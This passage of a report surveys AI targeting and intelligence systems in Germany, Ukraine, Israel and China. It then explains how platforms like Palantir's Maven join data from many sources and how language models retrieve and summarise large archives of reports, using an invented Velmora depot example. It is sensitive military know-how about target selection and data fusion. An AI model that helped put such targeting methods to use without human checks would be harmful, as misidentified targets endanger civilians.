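Germany has no equivalent of Maven in service. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the military's cyber command, ruled out buying MSS for the time being in April 2026, mainly over concerns about national control. By September his command was reviewing 30 other products, and he hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). He expects the full system in mid-2028. Most of the bidders are German, including the sensor maker Hensoldt, which is working with Helsing, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026).

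Helsing announced its own platform, Clarity, on 11 November 2026. It consists of hundreds of AI agents, programs that each handle one kind of analysis. Some examine satellite images and drone video, while others process written reports or radio signals. A lead agent combines their findings, according to 24tv.ua's *Від розвідки до удару за секунди*. If independent sources agree and the confidence is high enough, Clarity proposes a target and shows the evidence for it. It also suggests a weapon and prepares the data the weapon needs. A long-range missile needs exact coordinates, while an autonomous drone may need a search area and a description of the target. An operator must approve both the target and the transfer of data to the weapon.

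This description comes from Helsing, which has published no independently confirmed results for Clarity's speed or accuracy. The company has declined to say whether any armed force uses the product, according to CNA's *Helsing enters market for battlefield software built on combat data*. Trams's *Deutsches Start-up bringt KI aufs Gefechtsfeld* cites a *Der Spiegel* report that Clarity is already in a technical selection test for the German military. Playtech's *Un sistem AI european promite să identifice ținte militare în câteva secunde* cites the *Financial Times* as saying that it was tested in Ukraine. A buyer might want to test the weapon suggestions separately, since Helsing sells one of the drones that such software could recommend.

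Uranos KI, one of two other relevant German projects, is a surveillance system for large areas of NATO's eastern flank that combines data from drones, ground sensors, robots and cameras. The military gave competing contracts to Helsing, for about €80 million, and to Airbus with the drone maker Quantum Systems, for about €56 million. Each side will deliver four complete systems, and the military will test them side by side for several years before choosing one, according to United Networker's *Verteidigungsministerium vergibt KI-Auftrag an Airbus und Helsing*. This is a better way to find out which software works than the approach used in most of the purchases described so far, though the public may never see the results.

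The other is a trial of Ukraine's Delta system. In November 2026, hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* reported that Germany wants to develop Delta further with Ukraine and test it in its own forces. A letter of intent makes Germany the first partner country with access, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine will grant Germany access to the DELTA digital combat system*.

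### Ukraine

Delta is Ukraine's own system for sharing intelligence, planning operations and coordinating drones. Members of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer reconnaissance group, began it in 2014 and 2015 as a digital map where people marked Russian positions. Nobody checked the entries well enough, so false ones piled up and commanders couldn't tell which tanks were really there. The developers later added data from about 350 surveillance cameras, satellites and reconnaissance missions. TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* reports that the military disbanded the original unit in January 2021 and that Delta had only about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022.

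Ukraine's Delta system now has more than 200,000 users. In August 2025 the defence minister authorised it at every level of the armed forces. It brings together drone data, radio intercepts and satellite images, and a module called Vezha uses AI to mark enemy equipment in reconnaissance footage. Soldiers also record results in it. In June 2026 alone they entered more than 200,000 drone strikes, according to UA.NEWS, which cites the defence ministry. The number of users and the years of fighting leave no reasonable doubt that the system is used in operations, but the ministry's strike totals don't show how often Vezha marks the wrong object.

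Ukraine has also used Palantir's software since 2022. The company's Gotham platform combines satellite images and sensor reports with more than 660,000 sightings that civilians sent in through a chatbot, according to Il Foglio's *Palantir ha aiutato l’Ucraina, che ora ha costruito un sistema di dati* (2026). Gotham therefore also processes short written reports from untrained observers. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that work with Palantir had brought AI into the handling of intelligence data and the planning of long-range strikes, and had produced a system for analysing Russian air attacks, according to LB.ua's *Україна спільно з компанією Palantir створила систему детального аналізу повітряних атак* (2026). His statement confirms from the customer's side that Palantir helps with targeting, but not Karp's claim that the company is responsible for most of it.

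Il Foglio also quotes a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur who considers Delta better than Palantir's software at collecting data. No published test compares them. Ukraine uses both, so they may well serve different purposes.

The Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine built with Palantir and opened in January 2026, is a place to train models, though it is often listed among Ukrainian targeting systems. Developers who pass a security check get access to images and thermal recordings from Shahed drone attacks. By May, more than 100 companies were training over 80 models there, including one that learns to tell a Shahed from a Ukrainian drone or a bird. Some of the models will run in command centres and others on interceptor drones, according to Фокус's *От ПВО до deepstrikes*. Those on interceptors would be part of a weapon, so only some of the Dataroom's output is decision support. The defence ministry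 aims to identify 100 percent of air targets and intercept at least 95 percent.

Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform holds more than 5 million labelled battlefield frames for training AI, mostly from Delta, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Helsing launches European alternative to Palantir’s military AI*. By comparison, Project Maven's first training sets needed about 150,000 labelled images. Much less is public about Ukraine's analysis of text. Radio intercepts go into Delta, but the ministry has not described how software transcribes, translates or searches them.

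### Israel

Israel has used two targeting systems extensively in Gaza, both reportedly built within its military intelligence. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender scores people. Most of what is known about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

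The officers said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and rated from 1 to 100 how likely each person was to be a militant. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspect, mainly to check that the suspect was a man. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample by hand and knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

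The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It has been more open about the Gospel, which it described on its website in 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. Six insiders agree on the details, which is strong evidence that Lavender existed and that officers acted on its output. The evidence for the 10 percent figure is weaker because nobody outside the military has seen the sample or knows what counted as an error.

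The Israeli system most relevant to document analysis is a language model. In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was training one on a vast collection of Arabic phone calls and messages. Commercial models worked well on formal written Arabic but less well on spoken dialects. The unit wanted a tool that could answer questions about the people it was monitoring. The reporters could not establish whether it was in use. A month later The New York Times described an Arabic-language chatbot that Israeli officers were already using to analyse messages and social media posts, though it had trouble with slang. The two reports may concern the same model.

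### China

The evidence on China consists mainly of research papers, patents and procurement notices. The security company Recorded Future used such material in *Artificial Eyes*, published in June 2025. It concluded that the Chinese military and its suppliers had very probably adapted foreign and Chinese language models, including models from Meta and DeepSeek, for intelligence tasks.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a model intended for gathering and processing intelligence. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which is very little for a language model. ChatBIT was a research project, and Reuters did not report that any headquarters used it.

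Procurement notices are somewhat better evidence than papers because they show that a unit was willing to pay for a product, though not that the product arrived or that anyone liked it. Drinkall describes integrating AI into military planning as a national priority for China, but cites a 2019 source for this and concentrates on the United States because the public record there is much fuller. China may therefore be further ahead or further behind than its documents suggest.

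### Text, images and targeting

The table compares the systems by the material they mainly work on and by their connection to targeting.

| Country | System | Main material | Role in targeting | Furthest documented stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | ASGARD | Mixed battlefield data | Direct | Exercises |
| UK | Adarga's tools | Text | None documented | Trial |
| France | ARTEMIS.IA | Images, intercepts, maps | Through intelligence | Operational use |
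| France | GenIAl.intradef | Text and speech | None documented | Everyday use |
| France | Mistral's models | Text and speech at first | None documented | Procurement |
| Germany | Clarity | Images, signals and text | Direct, by design | Selection test, according to press reports |
| Germany | Uranos KI | Cameras and other sensors | Through surveillance | Procurement |
| Ukraine | Delta | Drone data, intercepts, satellite images | Direct | War |
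| Ukraine | Brave1 Dataroom | Images and thermal recordings | Trains air-defence models | In use by developers |
| Israel | Gospel | Mixed intelligence | Direct | War |
| Israel | Lavender | Surveillance data on people | Direct | War, according to insiders |
| Israel | Unit 8200's language model | Intercepted speech and messages | Unknown | Training; possibly in use |
| China | Adapted language models | Text | Unknown | Research and procurement |

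Text tools in Britain and France are mostly for staff work or general analysis, while the systems that contribute directly to targeting use images, signals or several sources at once. Israel is the main exception. Lavender reportedly picked out people from records of their communications and contacts, and a model that answers questions about intercepted calls could contribute to the same decisions. Clarity would link text analysis to targeting more closely, because a written report could supply the second source that turns an object in a satellite image into a proposed target. Misreading that report could then lead to the wrong target being proposed, just as misidentifying a vehicle in an image could.

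## How data from many sources is joined into one picture

Before software can search reports or propose a target, it has to combine records that different organisations made for different purposes. In 2024 Central Command's installation of MSS drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number had since grown significantly. Many sensors have their own data formats, and analysts used to consult each sensor's data separately, sometimes from printouts. Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that gathering the data had taken 97 percent of analysts' time and left 3 percent for analysis, though these figures are probably an impression rather than a measurement.

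Palantir publishes technical documentation for Foundry, its commercial data platform, but not for MSS. In the unpublished MSS documentation that CSIS reviewed, Palantir describes the system as "powered by the Palantir Platform". MSS therefore probably uses the same basic methods as Foundry, but the Foundry documentation can't show which settings the Pentagon or NATO has chosen.

### Taking in and labelling data

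The first step, ingestion, is to copy files into the platform or connect it to a live feed. The software then converts the data to common formats, because source systems may record positions in degrees or as military grid references, and times in local or universal time. In 2024 a Palantir executive declined to name the Pentagon systems that feed MSS, but said the company wanted to be able to add any new sensor or AI tool the government bought (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

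Each record also needs a time, a place and a classification. The time can be hard to determine because a record may have several dates. A satellite may have taken a picture in 2016 that someone uploaded in 2023 and an analyst described in 2025. If a platform keeps only the latest date, the picture will seem nine years newer than it is. Foundry can require a classification for every dataset, in which case whoever brings in the raw data must set one.

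### The ontology

An ontology is a shared data model that represents units, places, reports and events as linked objects. Palantir's *What is the Foundry Ontology?* explains how Foundry builds one from ordinary tables. Each table becomes a type of object, each row an object, each column a property, and each join between two tables a link. A table of airfields would produce one object per airfield, with runway length as a property. If a table of squadrons includes the code of each squadron's home airfield, the software can use that code to link the squadron to the airfield. A user who clicks on the airfield then sees its squadrons without knowing that they came from another database.

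Objects in Foundry also have actions, which can write changes back to the original system. Palantir's *The Ontology system* mostly describes airlines, hospitals and factories. Its one military example is an ontology that joins information on the readiness of deployed forces with reconnaissance and target selection.

Some direct evidence suggests that MSS works this way too. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI work in NATO's Maven task force, spoke of the ontology his team had created. The exercise staff in Stavanger use MSS to convert data and build linked datasets for their scenarios, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026).

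### Entity matching

The airfield tables are easy to join because both contain the same code. Often tables share no code, and the software has to determine whether two records describe the same site, person or unit. This is called entity matching or entity resolution.

Comparing every record with every other soon becomes impractical, since a million records make about 500 billion pairs. Most systems therefore begin with "blocking", which *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as sorting records into groups so that records in different groups are unlikely to match. If the million records are split into a thousand equal groups and compared only within them, about 500 million pairs remain. However, two records of the same site are never compared if they share no group.

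A matching program then gives each remaining pair a score from 0 to 1 and accepts pairs above some threshold. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) explains that if the program is a language model, the records must first be converted to text, either separately or as a pair. A threshold set too low produces false matches, such as a clinic merged with the barracks next door, while one set too high leaves a single site listed as two.

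Records of places are particularly hard to match. *Conflating point of interest (POI) data* (2023), a review of matching methods, notes that one place may have several names and that databases use different categories for places. Locations don't always show whether two records describe the same place. *Omni Geometry Representation Learning vs Large Language Models for Geospatial Entity Resolution* (2025) gives one example in which two databases put the same place more than 7 km apart, and another in which two different places have identical names and overlapping outlines.

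SoftwareOne's listing *AIP for Entity Resolution* describes a commercial Palantir tool that suggests similar people, organisations or products and has a screen for confirming matches. The listing does not show that MSS uses this tool. A person can use the screen to reject false matches, but it is much less help with matches the software never suggested.

Once the system has matched records, it must merge them by selecting which name, date or description to keep. The 2023 review found that most research deals with matching. Merging may matter just as much to a military user, because two correctly matched records can still contain conflicting descriptions of what a building is.

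### MIDB and MARS

Much of the American data on foreign bases and infrastructure is in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. It dates from the 1980s, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, while SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space* dates its design to the 1990s. Kathy Bukolt, who leads the programme to replace MIDB, compared using it to looking at a spreadsheet.

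People often update MIDB by hand. The Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) allowed only accounts belonging to the "responsible producer" for a subject to create, update or delete controlled records in the database. Other users with the right permissions could send that producer a change request. This keeps careless edits out, but a correction from another user depends on that user submitting it and the producer acting on it.

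A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data on places that had been a low priority, such as Syria, was 10 or 20 years old. Some staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. A similar effort that began in 2017 covered several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and updating the critical information took more than a year.

In November 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) lists the reasons: MIDB could not store all the information that forces needed, had nothing on space or cyberspace, and relied heavily on manual work. Hundreds of other systems nevertheless connected to it. The audit was about MIDB's replacement, so GAO did not set out to count wrong records. Its only recommendation was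 a better plan for consulting the replacement's future users.

That replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which the DIA began developing in 2018. MARS is meant to take in far more data and automate much of the updating. GAO pointed out that no single data model could hold its mix of audio, text, images and signals, so MARS would have to combine several, which private companies had little experience of doing. To make it easier to connect MARS to hundreds of other systems, the DIA planned a simplified "thin" data model, with roughly ten tags for the datasets MARS shares with them. The DIA also wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records. This could make corrections quicker, but it could also make mistakes easier to introduce, because GAO could not tell how the agency would check all the changes in time.

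The schedule for MARS has slipped repeatedly. Defense News' *Defense Intelligence Agency continues progress on MARS database* (2021) describes early versions for infrastructure and the structure of foreign forces, released in 2020 and 2021. In November 2023, the DIA's director expected full operation in 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *DIA ramps up new database on foreign military capabilities* (2023). By October 2024, the date had moved to 2026, Defense One (2024) reported.

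The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still makes MIDB the authoritative national database for all target lists and for no-strike lists, which name places that forces should not attack. MIDB and MARS are both now in use, and the Los Angeles Times describes the full move to MARS as years behind schedule. A modern map display may therefore depend on a record that someone typed in decades ago. According to the doctrine, "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for targeting. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* reports a similar complaint in 2026 from Greg Ryckman, a DIA deputy director, that valuable intelligence remains in disconnected systems.

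### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and how it was changed. In an example Bukolt gave of why it matters, analysts using MARS noticed conflicting information about two facilities and traced it to a faulty source whose error had spread to hundreds of records. She said they corrected the records 21 hours faster than they could have in MIDB. She could not say how the error got into MIDB or how long it had been there.

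Provenance also shows whether sources are independent. If three databases list a building as a command post because all three copied one report, they count as only one source. Such copying is harder to notice when a platform mixes secret intelligence with public data. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both kinds of data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

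Foundry's lineage graph shows which datasets feed into others, and this is enough to trace the origin of a bad table. But to judge a single statement about a building, an analyst needs the source and date of that statement.

### An invented example

Suppose three systems hold a record of the same compound, in an invented place called Velmora.

| | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|
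| System | Official target database | Image-analysis system | Map-notes tool |
| Date | 2014 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Name | Velmora Ammunition Depot | Velmora depot | Hillside Warehouse |
| Site number | 4471 | 4471 | None |
| Type | Ammunition storage | Ammunition storage, copied from A | Food warehouse |
| Location | Centre of the compound | Centre of the compound | Road entrance, 900 m away |
| Remark | Six storage buildings | Buildings intact, lorries loading | Army left in 2020; aid agency stores food here |

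The platform joins records A and B immediately because they share a site number. Record C has no site number, so the software has to rely on name, location and type. If it groups records by type and compares only those within the same group, it puts C with civilian warehouses and never compares it with A.

Suppose the software does compare them, with name and location each counting for 40 percent of the score and type for 20 percent. The names are barely alike (0.2), the locations are fairly close (0.4) and the types differ (0). The total is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.24. With a threshold of 0.8, the software rejects the match. If the threshold were lowered to 0.2, it would accept the match, but it would also merge the depot with many of its neighbours.

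A planner who opens the joined object sees a name, a type, an exact location, a photograph from 2025 and two records that agree, with no blank fields. The lorries seem to confirm that the depot is active, though they could be loading food. Record C may appear as a separate pin 900 m away, or not at all if nobody has connected the map-notes tool. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst's 2019 remark about the site of the Minab school in Iran was likewise in a tool that was not linked to the official database.

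Matching C correctly might not be enough. If the platform keeps the value from the newest record, B's "ammunition storage" from 2025 replaces C's "food warehouse" from 2021, even though B's author only copied the type from A. If the platform stored provenance for each field, a planner who checked it would see that the type dates from 2014.

### Access rules that follow the data

Joining data also makes it harder to control who sees what. Foundry's classification controls, which are off by default and which Palantir has to help configure, combine several conditions. A user might need to hold a secret clearance and belong to one of the countries on a release list. In an example from Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls*, a user need only belong to either the British or the Canadian group to open data marked for release to both. A new dataset made from several others takes the highest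 classification among them.

Palantir's *Access control propagation* distinguishes mandatory controls, such as classifications, from filters that hide particular rows or columns. Mandatory controls also apply to anything derived from the data, while filters apply only when the original data is read. If a language model summarizes rows on behalf of an officer who is allowed to see them, the filter does not apply to the summary. To protect the summary too, an administrator has to use a mandatory control.

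Palantir's *Markings* explains that markings, another mandatory control, can hide a file even from search results. This is sensible for protecting an informant, but it could also keep a planner from seeing Record C, with no sign that anything is missing. Developers with the right permission can remove a marking when they process data, for example after deleting names. The lineage graph highlights where code has done this, according to Palantir's *See the impact of Marking changes*.

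### When joined data becomes a new secret

Facts that are harmless alone can become sensitive when combined. Security experts say that Iran used social media, fitness apps and advertising data to work out the routines of American bases in the Middle East, including shift changes and meal times. Together with satellite images, reportedly from Russia, this data showed where and when troops gathered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Iran used data from social media, fitness apps and satellites* (2026). In The World's *How Google Maps leaves US service members exposed* (2026), the Bellingcat researcher Sebastian Vandermeersch says that even a gym or dining hall labelled on Google Maps helps to build such a "pattern of life", but that Google Maps was not the Iranians' only source.

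A platform like MSS can reveal sensitive information by combining its owner's data. Fuel deliveries, leave rosters and aircraft repairs may each be unclassified, but a table that joins them might reveal when a squadron will deploy. Giving the table the highest classification among its inputs doesn't help, because all the inputs are unclassified. Someone has to recognise that the combination is sensitive and raise its classification. Palantir's documentation describes a similar problem with medical records, which may identify patients even without names once someone combines them with other files.

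### National rules inside NATO's system

A NATO member that shares intelligence can limit who receives it and what they do with it. Those limits used to depend largely on people remembering not to forward an email. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that the NATO staff responsible for the data now build the limits into MSS NATO as rules. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, his team can tag the image's metadata to keep it out of the targeting workflows.

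Lubecke said that the protections are "cryptographically bound" to the data as it moves between NATO's targeting system, its intelligence system and its operations-centre software. In general, such binding uses a digital signature that covers both the data and its label, so a receiving system can detect a change to either. The signature doesn't prove that the label was correct, and the receiving system still has to enforce the label.

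The tag in Lubecke's example could keep planners from seeing evidence against a target. The image that a country withholds from targeting might be the one that shows a school where an older record lists a barracks. Planners could not use that image to reject the target unless the rule still let them consult it when checking targets.

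## How language models search and summarise large document sets

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a military archive usually holds far more. Suppose an intelligence staff has 10,000 reports of 800 words each on the region around Velmora, the invented place whose official record lists a food warehouse as an ammunition depot. The collection comes to 8 million words, or roughly 11 million tokens at the ratio in Stanley's court statement (about four tokens to every three words). A model that accepts a million tokens at a time could process less than a tenth of it at once.

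The staff can have software select a few reports for the model, which leaves most of the collection unread. Alternatively, they can run the model over the whole collection in batches and condense the results, but this discards most of what each report contains.

### Finding the relevant passages

Retrieval means selecting passages from a large collection for a language model to use in answering a question. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, describe the usual arrangement. A search system takes the user's question and returns excerpts from the documents. A program then combines these with the question in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It is often cheaper than retraining the model on the documents, and staff can make a new report searchable without changing the model.

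Before anyone asks a question, software splits each report into passages. At 200 words per passage, the Velmora collection yields 40,000 passages. A cut can separate a sentence from its context. If one passage ends with "The army left the depot in 2020" and the next begins with "An aid agency now keeps food there", the second passage no longer shows which place "there" is. Many developers let neighbouring passages overlap to reduce this problem.

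An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This model is a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It also turns the question into a vector. Wolfe, in *The Basics of AI-Powered (Vector) Search*, explains how the software ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *p*:

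$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

With vectors of two numbers, a question at (2, 1) and a passage at (4, 2) score 1 because both point the same way. A passage at (1, 3) scores 5 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.71, and one at (−1, 2) scores 0. The calculation divides by the lengths of the vectors, so the score depends only on their directions.

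A computer can score 40,000 passages almost instantly. For many millions of passages, developers often use approximate methods that compare the question with only some of the vectors. These methods are much faster but occasionally miss the best match.

A high score means that two texts resemble each other, not that one answers the other. "The depot is active" and "the depot is not active" may have very similar vectors, and so may passages about site 4471 and site 4417. Many search systems therefore run a keyword search as well. Neither method helps much with a report that mentions only "Hillside Warehouse" when the question is about the "Velmora depot", because nothing in the report connects the two names. The search also leaves out any file that the platform's access rules hide from the user.

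The documentation for SBERT, a software library for making such vectors, describes a further step called re-ranking. A second model, a cross-encoder, processes the question together with one passage and scores the pair. Because it processes both texts at once, it can more easily detect a "not" or a wrong date. It is slower because it has to run on every pair, whereas the software can compute the passage vectors once and store them. A system might therefore re-rank only the best 1,000 passages from the first search and keep 200, though re-ranking can't recover a passage that the first search left out.

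### Drafting the answer

The program puts the chosen passages into the prompt, each with a label such as a report number and a date. It adds the question and an instruction to answer only from these passages and to cite the labels. The model then generates the answer, including the citations, one token at a time. Software can easily check that a cited report exists and was in the prompt, but someone still has to compare the report with the sentence that cites it. When Johansson and Riihonen questioned Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on the now outdated GPT-4 Turbo, it sometimes cited web pages that did not contain what it attributed to them.

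The model stores nothing between questions, so the program has to resend the earlier questions and answers with each new one. Even a short conversation can therefore use many tokens.

If the system retrieves 200 whole reports from the Velmora collection, the model processes 160,000 words, or 2 percent of the total. The other 9,800 reports have no influence on the answer. This works well for a question that one good report can settle, such as "When did the army leave the depot?", but badly for one like "How many reports mention lorries at night?" If 300 reports mention them, at least 100 never reach the model, and a reader may not be able to tell this from the answer. If the system passes on 200 passages instead of 200 reports, the model processes only 0.5 percent of the collection, and the passages might come from as few as 50 reports.

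### What is known about retrieval in Maven

Palantir has not published the design of document search in MSS, but Maven Threads is probably a version of the company's commercial tool AIP Threads. CSIS quotes the unpublished MSS manual as saying that Maven Threads lets users carry out "a variety of tasks and ad hoc analyses" with documents they upload, and Palantir's *AIP Threads [Beta]* describes the commercial tool in nearly the same words. The manual's description of the assistants in another tool, Maven Agent Studio, also matches Palantir's commercial documentation.

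In AIP Threads, a user selects documents, asks questions about them and gets answers with citations. According to Palantir's *Getting started*, the tool can give the model either the full text of the documents or only the relevant chunks. Someone who uploads forty reports and asks for a summary in chunk mode would probably get a summary of only the chunks that the search selected. A reply on Palantir's user forum, *Help with AI Agent for Document Analysis in Palantir AIP*, suggests splitting documents that are too long for the model and storing the pieces in the ontology.

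The steps above describe the commercial product and the general method, not MSS specifically. It is not publicly known how long the passages are in MSS, how many of them reach the model, or whether the software re-ranks them.

The CDAO says that the Gemini model on GenAI.mil uses retrieval-augmented generation and also draws on Google Search. It says this "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) but gives no figures.

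### Summarising in stages

Some questions cannot be answered from a few passages. A commander who asks what changed around Velmora this year wants an account of the whole collection. A program can sort the 10,000 reports into 200 groups of 50 and have the model summarise each 40,000-word group. If each summary is 500 words long, the model then has 100,000 words to reduce to a final text of 1,000. The first stage shortens the text by a factor of 80 and the second by a factor of 100, so the overall ratio is 8,000 to 1.

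Computing power is probably sufficient, since one pass through the collection takes about 11 million tokens, around half a percent of what MSS users process on the top-secret network in a day. The problem is that each report gets, on average, only ten words in the group summary and a tenth of a word in the final text. Most reports are therefore left out of the final text, and the instructions to the model strongly affect which ones are included. A request for "significant enemy activity" would probably exclude the remark that an aid agency keeps food in a warehouse.

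Staged summaries can also lose a pattern made up of many small facts. Suppose 40 of the reports each mention the same white lorry in passing. If the program forms the groups at random, about 33 groups will contain one of these reports and only three or four will contain more than one. A single mention looks trivial, so the model may drop it almost every time, and the final stage can't restore it. Sorting the reports by place before grouping them would bring some of the mentions together. But if the lorry was travelling between towns, sorting by place would separate them, and sorting by date might work better.

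Each summary also has to include the source report numbers with the facts. If the first stage omits them, a reader who doubts a sentence in the final text has to search the whole collection to find its source.

Johansson and Riihonen tested summarising on a much smaller scale. They asked Copilot to summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report in different lengths and formats, and it kept the essential points. It also condensed thousands of lines of dialogue from a published transcript of a drone operation into a coherent incident report. These were informal trials on single documents, so they are weak evidence of how well it would summarise 10,000 reports that overlap and contradict one another. Proper measurements are needed to establish how often machine summaries are wrong. Johansson and Riihonen also found that the same conversation could produce different answers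 on another day. In a staged summary, such differences could affect any of the 200 group summaries and then carry over into the final text.

### Extracting facts into tables

A model can also go through the reports one at a time and fill in a row of a table for each. The columns might be the date, the place, the type of event, the number of vehicles and the sentence the facts came from. Ordinary software can then count the vehicles by month or put the events on a map. This suits the question about lorries at night much better than retrieval does, because the model processes every report and the software does the arithmetic.

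The table is only useful for questions that its designer anticipated. If it has no column for who owns a building, the aid agency appears in none of the 10,000 rows, and adding the column later means running the model over all 8 million words again. Reports that describe two events need two rows. A blank cell in the column for number of vehicles may mean that the report gave no number or that the model missed it.

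Commercial cloud services already offer parts of this. Microsoft's language service, which Johansson and Riihonen examined, can find the names of people, places and organisations and sort them by type. It can also identify which person or place a name refers to and link to the Wikipedia article. This is useful for a capital city, but a warehouse outside Velmora has no article. The staff would still need entity matching to put "Hillside Warehouse" and "Velmora depot" in the same row.

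In MSS, a tool called Maven Logic lets users who cannot program build and test their own functions with a language model. Such a function could fill in a table like this one, but CSIS does not report that anyone uses it this way.

### Comparing reports

Finding contradictions requires comparing reports with each other. As in entity matching, there are too many pairs to check them all, so a program might first group rows about the same place in the same month. The model can then examine each small group and list the disagreements. Many disagreements are harmless. For example, a report of six storage buildings in 2014 and a report of four in 2025 may both be correct.

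Similarity scores help find the pairs but can't show whether they conflict. If one rule requires units to report an accident within 24 hours and another within 72 hours, the two are almost identical as text, which is why someone should look at them. The table also needs a column for the original source, so that the software can detect when reports agree only because they were copied from one another.

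### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent here is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets its output trigger further searches. The model writes a query, the search system returns passages, and the program adds them to the prompt. The model then writes either another query or an answer. This can find documents that a single search would miss. For example, a query for "Velmora depot" might return a report which mentions that drivers call the place Hillside Warehouse. The model can then search for that name and find the aid agency's deliveries.

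An agent that runs ten searches and reads 50 new reports each time covers at most 500 reports, or 5 percent of the collection. It may stop as soon as the passages it has found seem to answer the question, even if the next search would have contradicted them. Each query also builds on earlier queries and results, so an early mistake can misdirect later searches. If the program logs the queries, a checker can at least see which names the agent never searched for.

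*Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) lists "deep research" among the functions of GenAI.mil. In commercial products, "deep research" usually means an agent that searches many times and writes a report. Palantir uses "agent" more loosely, for an assistant with access to particular information and tools, so an agent in MSS does not necessarily search more than once.

The table compares the four routes for the Velmora collection.

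| Route | Text the model processes | Suits | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving 200 reports | 160,000 words (2%) | A fact that a few reports state | Relevant reports below the cut; totals |
| Summarising in stages | All 8 million words, then 100,000 words of summaries | An overview | Single mentions; patterns spread across groups |
| Extraction into a table | All 8 million words | Counts and timelines | Anything without a column |
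| An agent with ten searches | Up to 400,000 words (5%) | Following up names and leads | Whatever it never searches for |

A staff could combine them, for instance by extracting a table from everything and then retrieving the reports behind a surprising number.

### Intelligence summaries in Maven

In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had begun to build Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, into MSS in late 2024. This is the best-known military use of language models on text, but also one of the least documented. According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the article, the military used the system to identify likely targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence from the field. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* gives the same list and attributes it to public statements.

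That list covers the system as a whole and doesn't identify which part wrote the summaries. It was very probably Claude, because summarising is a job for a language model and CSIS says that Claude had powered these functions in MSS until then. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments" during the strikes on Iran. That would go beyond condensing the evidence, because an assessment normally includes a judgement about what the evidence means. None of these accounts includes an example of a summary, the number of reports behind it or how anyone checked it.

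Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an optional add-on to Maven, since Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before it had any language model. The article describes Claude as a sophisticated interface to Maven's other parts. This is convincing for images and maps but less so for text, because a model that detects vehicles can't condense a stack of reports. The Pentagon has since ordered Claude's removal and Grok now runs inside MSS, so a different model may be writing the summaries.

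Language models in Maven process some text that other software produces. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until 2025, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from computer vision and find patterns over time. Each detection is a short record, such as a vehicle type with a time and a position. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which MSS imported detections from another company's AI system and users could then ask an agent about them. A pattern found this way can be no more reliable than the detections. If the vision model misses lorries under trees, the language model may well report that traffic stops at the edge of the forest.

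### Machine-made products at the NGA and the CIA

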